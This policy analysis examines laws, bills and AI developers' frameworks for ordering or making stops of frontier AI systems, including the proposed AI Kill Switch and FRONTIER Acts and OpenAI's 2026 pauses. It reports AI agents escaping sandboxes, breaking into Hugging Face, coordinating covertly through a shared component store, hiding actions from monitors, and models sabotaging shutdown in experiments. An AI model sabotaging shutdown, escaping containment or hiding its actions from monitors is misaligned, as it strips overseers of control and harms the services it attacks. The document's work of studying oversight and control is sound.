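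According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, an online law library, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The required contents don't include whether the model is still running.

California's rules on safety frameworks come closest to a duty to stop running a model. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. A company that had promised to withdraw a model at a certain threshold could therefore be in breach if it kept the model online. But the company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

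Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Incident reporting depends on the company to notice an incident and decide that it qualifies, and an auditor who examines the company's records may find one it missed. But neither auditors nor the officials who receive the reports can take a model offline.

### The shutdown requirement that California rejected

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to build in the ability to perform a "full shutdown". That meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

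Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model.

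None of these reasons was an objection to being able to switch a model off. Newsom's complaint about size also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires much less of companies, which probably mattered more than which ones it covers.

### Federal policy before the bill

The federal government hasn't filled the gap. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up only a voluntary testing framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

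Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites both the June order, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law", and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Who would need a kill switch

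The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

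The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

Under the revenue condition, a newcomer could release an extremely capable first model and have no duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. An established developer would probably have duties for all its large systems as soon as one of them earned enough, because the bill refers to any covered technology "of such covered entity". A company that only publishes weights for download would probably not be covered, because it runs no service, although the department must consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions.

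Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rule, the department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. These resemble the options O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. The department would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

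H.R. 9917 doesn't require companies to test their shutdown procedures, whereas nuclear reactor crews must test their backup diesel generators. A company could therefore discover that its procedure doesn't work only when it receives an order. The department could require drills in its rule, but another provision would weaken that requirement. Under that provision, a "technical defect" that leads to a violation doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might argue that this exception applies.

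### The seven questions

| Question | Answer in H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence |
| What duty follows? | Carry out the order, which can go as far as a full shutdown; preserve the weights and operating data; notify users |
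| By when? | "As soon as practicable" for preserving, notifying and confirming; no separate deadline for the shutdown |
| On what condition does the system return? | None stated |
| Who checks? | The department must verify that the company obeyed; nobody has a stated duty to check that the system is safe to restart |
| What sanction applies? | Up to $20 million a day |

The top penalty would be $20 million "for each day on which such violation occurs", though some press reports give it as $20 million per violation. This penalty would cover every duty in the emergency provisions, so a company that shut its model down but failed to notify users could also face it. Other breaches of the Act would cost up to $2 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, 25 days of defying an order could cost a year's revenue from the system. The department would have to hold a hearing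 before imposing a fine, but could ask the Attorney General to go to court as soon as it believed a violation was about to occur.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to confirm that it has carried out the order, and the department to then check by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review. The EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. Preserving the weights would also keep a shutdown from destroying the evidence of what went wrong.

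### What counts as an incident

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
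- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the item about deaths and damage requires harm, so the department could act before anyone was hurt. The definition of loss of control is so broad that, read literally, it could include an office agent that deletes files it was told to keep. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

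The power to issue orders under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act requires a finding that a covered incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill's passage on designing shutdown capabilities, not in the requirement for issuing orders.

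The bill therefore probably wouldn't have remedied the events its sponsors cite. By June, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has shown that the model had concealed anything, caused mass harm or escaped control, so the department would probably have had no grounds for an order. Commerce could still have sent its letter, because the bill doesn't restrict export controls.

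The bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said this one began in an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also questions whether the bill would apply, and points out that OpenAI hadn't released the model involved. The lack of a release is a weaker reason for doubt. The bill applies only to companies that offer some large system to the public, but its definition of a covered system doesn't mention release, so an established developer's internal models could well be included.

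The testing exception is harder to get around. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company's servers have left that environment. A developer would answer that the attack was part of the test, and that the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle the question by limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

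### How an order would end

A company ordered to shut down a model has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the model must stay off in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days of the request, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The bill doesn't specify what happens if the company doesn't challenge the order, or challenges it and loses. It sets no expiry date for the order and doesn't require the department to tell the company what to fix. The company could fix the fault and prove it, yet still have no right to a decision on whether the model may return to service. California's DMV, by contrast, must lift a driverless-car suspension once the agency is satisfied.

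A competing bill introduced the same day, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, handles this much better. It comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce, without waiting for an incident, suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including a model the developer uses only internally.

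Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a provisional order served on 1 March would lapse by 15 April. The developer could apply for a hearing by 11 March and would get a decision within 30 days of applying. The department would have to justify the order. To keep the model restricted after 15 April, the department would need a final order based on a written finding. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

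Every order must also state the conditions for ending it, and the department must rescind the order once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. If the developer applies for rescission, the department has 14 days to decide. The penalty is up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

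Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the department issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A weakly supported order might therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days. That seems an acceptable risk in exchange for speed, given that the department can't repeat the order on the same facts.

The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like an attempt to prevent another order like June's, but it might not succeed. Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future Commerce Secretary could say that an order rested on that ground alone.

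### What would happen to the state laws

H.R. 9917 has no general clause displacing state AI law, though it would override state freedom-of-information laws for confidential material that companies submit. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this ban.

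In return, developers would face federal duties that are stricter in some respects. The FRONTIER Act counts stolen weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. Fines for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the rules. The largest developers would need a licensed outside body to assess their models continuously. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Neither H.R. 9917 nor the California law links outside assessment to a possible stop in this way.

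The bill would let states keep their powers over how people and businesses use AI, the protection of minors, and their own purchases. It would not affect the purchasing safeguards that Oregon's governor ordered in September, which include considering a kill switch for certain systems. It also doesn't list shutdown powers among the subjects it bars states from regulating, so a state might still be able to give its own officials those powers. Developers would challenge such a law.

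Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version that would have displaced state laws for only three years. The July bill sets no end date for preemption. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) covered a 1 December debate at which Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that even "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard because differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses.

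An economist at the trade group CCIA has estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a few reporting duties for the largest developers.

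On 19 November Trahan proposed a different approach, under which the federal rules would replace weaker state laws but not stronger ones. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Support, objections and prospects

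Supporters of the Kill Switch Act say that no American law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, also argues that developers with reliable controls will win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, ran the poll, and the reported result covers only the capability, which is easier to agree on than a government power to use it.

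The main practical objection is that customers could suddenly lose a service they depend on. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern for businesses. Under the bill, the department must consider backups when it writes its rule, but an emergency order doesn't have to provide for hospitals or utilities that use the model. An order could include an exception like the one in the Philips decree, which let the company keep supplying devices that the FDA considered medically necessary.

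The idea has support in both parties. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch alongside Lieu in October. Both men opposed slowing AI development and thought a bill could pass between the November elections and the start of the new Congress.

In late November H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Republicans on the committee had introduced four other AI bills that month, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would help federal agencies shut off AI agents on their own networks, but none would let the government stop a developer's model.

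Another proposal, from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency before release. It would apply to a model already in use only if the developer substantially modified it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, whereas under H.R. 9917 an unanswered request leaves the model switched off.

Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could still pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority, where Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post.

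## AI developers' own thresholds and pauses

Unless Congress passes such a bill, the company that built a frontier model will usually decide whether to stop it in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for handling models that become dangerously capable. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work over safety problems.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

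OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Each has a High and a Critical level. For cyberattacks they work like this:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI committed to |
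|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

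These levels aren't quite operating states, because they describe what a model could do if misused or on its own initiative, whereas a reactor's mode describes what the reactor is doing. Whether a model may run at a given level depends on the commitment attached to that level. Models that OpenAI treats as High for cyberattacks, for example, have been in public use since February 2026.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a level. Before release, it runs automated tests on the model, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a problem. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs those scores with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

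The framework deals mainly with the decision to release a model. A model already in use comes back under review if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use it, for example by publishing its weights, or if an update makes it unexpectedly more capable. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it promises to "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It doesn't promise to take the model offline during that review, so if outside researchers found a weakness like the one Amazon found in Fable 5, OpenAI could keep the model running without breaking the framework.

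OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

Anthropic has gone further in allowing for competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a developer who stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer, because its rivals continue. That argument has some force, but the leading developers are usually close together, so the exception probably covers most situations where a pause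 would matter.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's commitment to halt development was first tested in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the resulting slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

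The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the 2025 version left the responses to Critical levels unspecified. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached those levels, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after the Astra announcement.

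OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training and testing continued because it met new security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI could argue that this partial pause was consistent with its framework, because it hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI announced that decision on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which also declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run for future versions of the model on 28 August. It therefore never publicly classed Astra as Critical while treating its safeguards as inadequate, the situation in which it had promised to halt. The delay came before the classification, and OpenAI set its terms as it went along.

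OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later and called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI published some evidence for its judgement. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and left other systems within reach, to see whether a model would attack those instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for the earlier model. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has further filters behind them. OpenAI ran these tests itself and didn't publish the score that Astra would have needed, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

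### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI paused its staff's use of a model that could work on a task for a long time, after finding that the model also persisted when it ran into a restriction. Earlier models stopped and reported back, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later restored internal use with monitoring.

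The second incident, in July, affected other companies. About 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in an internal test of their hacking abilities, with reduced safeguards, got out onto the internet, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI, which could have switched the agents off, didn't trace it to them until four days later.

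OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the other workloads one by one. The FAA similarly required work on each 737 MAX before that aircraft could fly again, but OpenAI was inspecting itself.

In the third incident, on 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

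| What OpenAI paused | Trigger | How long | Condition for return | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of its latest models intended for release | The July intrusion and the early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| Its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the run | OpenAI |
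| Training and testing of its most capable models | A model's internet access on 20 September | 11 days | Repair of the flaws found in a test of its defences, and no internet access during training | OpenAI |

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to the company, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company repaired the flaws and reported that none of the routes the agents found had been both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or easy to detect.

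OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The ban on internet access during training remains, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't described what improvements would end the ban.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. In the summer, Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

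### New rules for stopping, and outside checks

After July, OpenAI introduced an internal rule for handling suspected security breaches. Automated monitors now watch the training and testing of its more capable models whenever those models use tools. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

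This resembles the default shutdown rule in a reactor licence, which also treats uncertainty as a reason to stop. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA did the opposite and let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying.

According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop research workloads, a "Control Room" that can cut off their further output within 35 seconds of a command. It is part of the system that runs the models, so research projects don't each need to build their own off switch. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to respond. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors first pick up a concern, and stopping it would not reverse what it had already done.

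These are still OpenAI's own rules, and its own employees must apply them. Outside checks began only recently, with a pilot review earlier in 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by 22 October.

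OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first outside organisations to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with access to internal systems could have told the public in early October that training had restarted, or that a repair hadn't worked. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision about a model.

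### The Medicare portal and the missing deadline

Pausing a model doesn't help the people it has already affected unless somebody tells them. In June 2026, one of the incidents involving OpenAI's systems led to access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later.

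OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on AI safety, does not commit it to reporting every incident to outsiders. If a reporting law covers an incident, OpenAI undertakes to report it within the legal deadline. Otherwise it considers whether contacting outsiders is "advisable". California's 15-day deadline applies only to certain kinds of serious incident, and an intrusion that injures nobody will often not be one of them.

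OpenAI had some reason for the delay. It was reviewing a large amount of its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It presumably wanted to be sure before raising an alarm. But an organisation whose systems may have been entered can check its own logs and close any security gap while the investigation continues, so a short early warning would have been more useful to it than a complete account later. American medical device makers have ten working days to report a correction made to reduce a health risk, whether or not they fully understand the fault.

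### Do the pauses show that self-restraint works?

There is a good case that developers' own thresholds and pauses work. OpenAI stopped in July and September without being ordered to, despite what it reported as great cost and delays to its research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. It also acted faster than an American regulator could have. Even the proposed AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the July intrusion, because of its exception for structured testing.

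The argument against relying on a voluntary pause is that it depends on the company's continued willingness. OpenAI decided what counted as a trigger and when the danger had passed, and it could have resumed after two days instead of 11. Its competitors had no duty to stop. Anthropic's removal of its pledge shows how easily a company can withdraw such a commitment once it becomes inconvenient.

The pauses don't show whether a company is willing to take a profitable product away from its customers. They all concerned training, testing, internal use or a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so no business lost a service it had built on and no rival gained those customers. When the US government asked Anthropic in June to withdraw two models already on sale, the company refused until it received an order. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025, but it could restore the previous version at once,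 so customers kept their service.

Companies also need the technical means to stop. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that no stop occurred in about 80% of them. Where a stop could have helped, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while for economic and informational harms the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the pattern suggests that OpenAI's Control Room addresses a real weakness, and that a law that only gave officials the authority to order a stop wouldn't be enough for AI agents.

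OpenAI itself has argued that policymakers have limited time to establish durable safeguards before AI capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them. That argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary pauses are sufficient.

### Can anyone enforce a broken promise?

If OpenAI classed a new model as Critical, admitted that its safeguards were inadequate, and kept developing it, a customer would probably have no claim for breach of contract. A published safety framework isn't normally part of a customer's agreement, though a large buyer could negotiate a clause that included it. Even then, the usual remedy would be compensation for the buyer's losses, which would be hard to show, rather than an order to stop development.

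Deception law is more promising. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and a company that secretly breaks a clear public promise about its product may be deceiving its customers. OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" is specific enough to test. Most of its other commitments are much harder to test because they promise safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The Commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. It is hard to accuse a company of deception when it changes its policy openly, so Anthropic faces little risk over a pledge it has publicly withdrawn.

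California offers the most direct route to enforcement, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. However, OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, and that document is weaker than its Preparedness Framework. Its third tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but without the promise to halt development. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and again judges what is acceptable. The document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, with some internal use. The state could argue that the stricter promise also counts, because OpenAI describes the two frameworks as working together, but OpenAI has kept that promise in the Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond its legal duties.

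The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't fill this gap because it is voluntary and creates no legal penalty for ignoring it. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments might still help an enforcer indirectly, because a company that claimed to have an outside auditor when it had none would be making a false statement of fact, which is far easier to prove than inadequate safeguards.

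## What would make a change of state binding for AI

An AI company that stops a dangerous system usually does so by choice and can usually restart it when it likes. The rules for reactors, aircraft and driverless cars suggest seven conditions that would turn that choice into a duty: a published trigger that people outside the company can observe, a named authority, a tested way of stopping, a short deadline, confirmation of the stop with records preserved, a written condition for restart, and a prompt review for the company. None of the forty AI instruments that Perez examined meets all seven, because none specifies when a stopped system may run again.

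### A trigger that outsiders can see

A trigger has little force if only the company can tell whether it has occurred. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act will require deployers to suspend dangerous systems, but Perez points out that they must judge the danger against instructions the provider wrote, with no independent means of finding risks. Only two triggers in the forty instruments are based on danger and don't depend on the regulated company's judgement: imminent harm to people in the Korean law, and the authority's own finding of serious harm in Vietnam's transitional rules.

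A better trigger would be an event that a bank, a hospital or a hacked company can see in its own records, such as an AI agent paying an account that the agent's owner never approved. These organisations often notice failures before the model's developer does.

Some of the worst dangers, though, appear first inside the company developing the model, for example when a model under test hides what it can do. A duty triggered only by events that outsiders can see could come too late to prevent the harm. Companies can also learn from a published threshold which test to train for. The law would therefore need inspectors as well as visible triggers. The EU has a scientific panel whose experts can alert the AI Office to a risky model, but they can't compel access to the model, and the Office doesn't have to act on their alerts. Perez suggests that credible evidence from a deployer should oblige the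 authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a set date. The same rule could apply to the panel's alerts.

Inspectors would also have to run their own tests. Anthropic's scaling policy acknowledges that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The policy responds by requiring a very high standard of evidence, which Perez reasonably considers a poor safeguard against a system that can tamper with that evidence.

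### Someone named to act

In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station, his shirt tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived.

Powers over AI can go unused in the same way when many people share them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave AI security tasks to five officials and put none of them in charge. Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped a model, and none of the five was involved.

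If the law named one agency, that agency would know the decision was its own. No single agency understands hospitals, banks and power grids, but a duty to consult the sector's regulator would largely address that problem, and the consultation could follow an emergency order if time was short. A government with a grudge might also misuse one agency's power to shut systems down, which is a reason to require written findings and quick review. Leaving the power scattered across agencies doesn't prevent misuse either, since the June order came from a department that nobody had chosen for the job.

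A named authority also makes it easier to check that an order is genuine. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A company that receives a shutdown order needs to know who may send one and how to verify it.

### A stop that works

An order to shut down an AI system has no effect if nobody can carry it out. Perez cites an experiment in which researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. These situations were contrived, but in a separate set of more realistic scenarios, models still resisted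 shutdown about 16% of the time. Even that rate is too high to rely on the model's cooperation. Companies should test controls that the agent can't interfere with, such as cancelling its passwords or cutting its network connection.

Companies will object that drills interrupt service to paying customers, but they could run the drills on a small share of traffic or move customers to a backup first. Reactor crews start their emergency diesel generators about once a month, which is generally considered a reasonable burden for a power station. A small software company might find monthly drills unreasonable, so the frequency could depend on what the agent can do, with more testing for an agent that moves money than for one that drafts letters.

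The deadline has to match the speed of the system. A 2025 US law gives online platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. An agent that makes 100 payments an hour could make 4,800 in that time.

A much shorter deadline means stopping before anyone understands the fault, and some of those stops will be mistaken. The law can reduce this problem by setting two deadlines, one in minutes for containing the system and one in days for investigating it. OpenAI already gives its own staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a similar legal limit looks feasible. The law could also slow the agent down. Perez proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible, during which a bank would hold a transfer or a computer would keep a deleted file recoverable. A late stop could then still prevent some of the damage. Urgent actions, such as releasing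 money for an emergency operation, would need an exception.

Someone must then make sure that the system stays stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and applied too few hand brakes to hold it. The air brakes provided the rest of the holding force until the lead locomotive caught fire and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, nothing supplied the air brakes, so the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. A stopped AI agent can also restart, for example if a backup server automatically launches another copy.

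A company's own confirmation is a weak check, but other firms can often confirm part of the stop. A bank knows whether it has cancelled the agent's access, and a cloud company knows whether a server is still running. The law can also penalize a false confirmation. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models trained on users' faces without proper consent, it required the company to swear to the deletion under penalty of perjury. Perez notes that outsiders still couldn't readily verify such a deletion, because copying a model takes little time.

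The duty to preserve records matters because cutting the power can destroy the logs needed to explain the fault. Those logs often contain customers' private data, so the law should limit who can open them and how long the company keeps them.

### A way back

The company needs to know what would end the stop. Officials can't write a test for a fault they haven't found, but they can decide beforehand what kind of evidence they will require. For example, an outside tester might have to reproduce the fault in the old version and then fail to reproduce it in the repaired one. Officials could fill in the details within days of the stop. The proposed FRONTIER Act would take roughly this approach by requiring every order to state the conditions for ending it.

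Prompt review protects the company if the authority is wrong. But it could make an emergency power ineffective if a company could get its system back just by filing a complaint. Keeping the system off during the review avoids that problem, as long as the reviewer has to decide quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a request for reconsideration fails if the department ignores it. It would be fairer for the order to lapse unless the authority defends it in time. Perez likewise proposes orders that expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. A dangerous system might then return because an overworked office missed a deadline, so the period should be long enough for the office to act.

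### Six places to halt an agent

Even an order that meets all these conditions can fail if it reaches only one company. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an AI agent, and several firms usually control them.

| Where to halt the agent | Who usually controls it | What a halt there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
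| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's program may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying processors, not running them |
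| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects outside the data centre remain, and logs may be lost |

In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Blocking access to the store was another possible intervention, which could have stopped the agents from coordinating while leaving each one running.

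No law in force provides for halting an agent at several places at once, and none covers the processors or the power supply. Voluntary cooperation is a poor substitute. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit.

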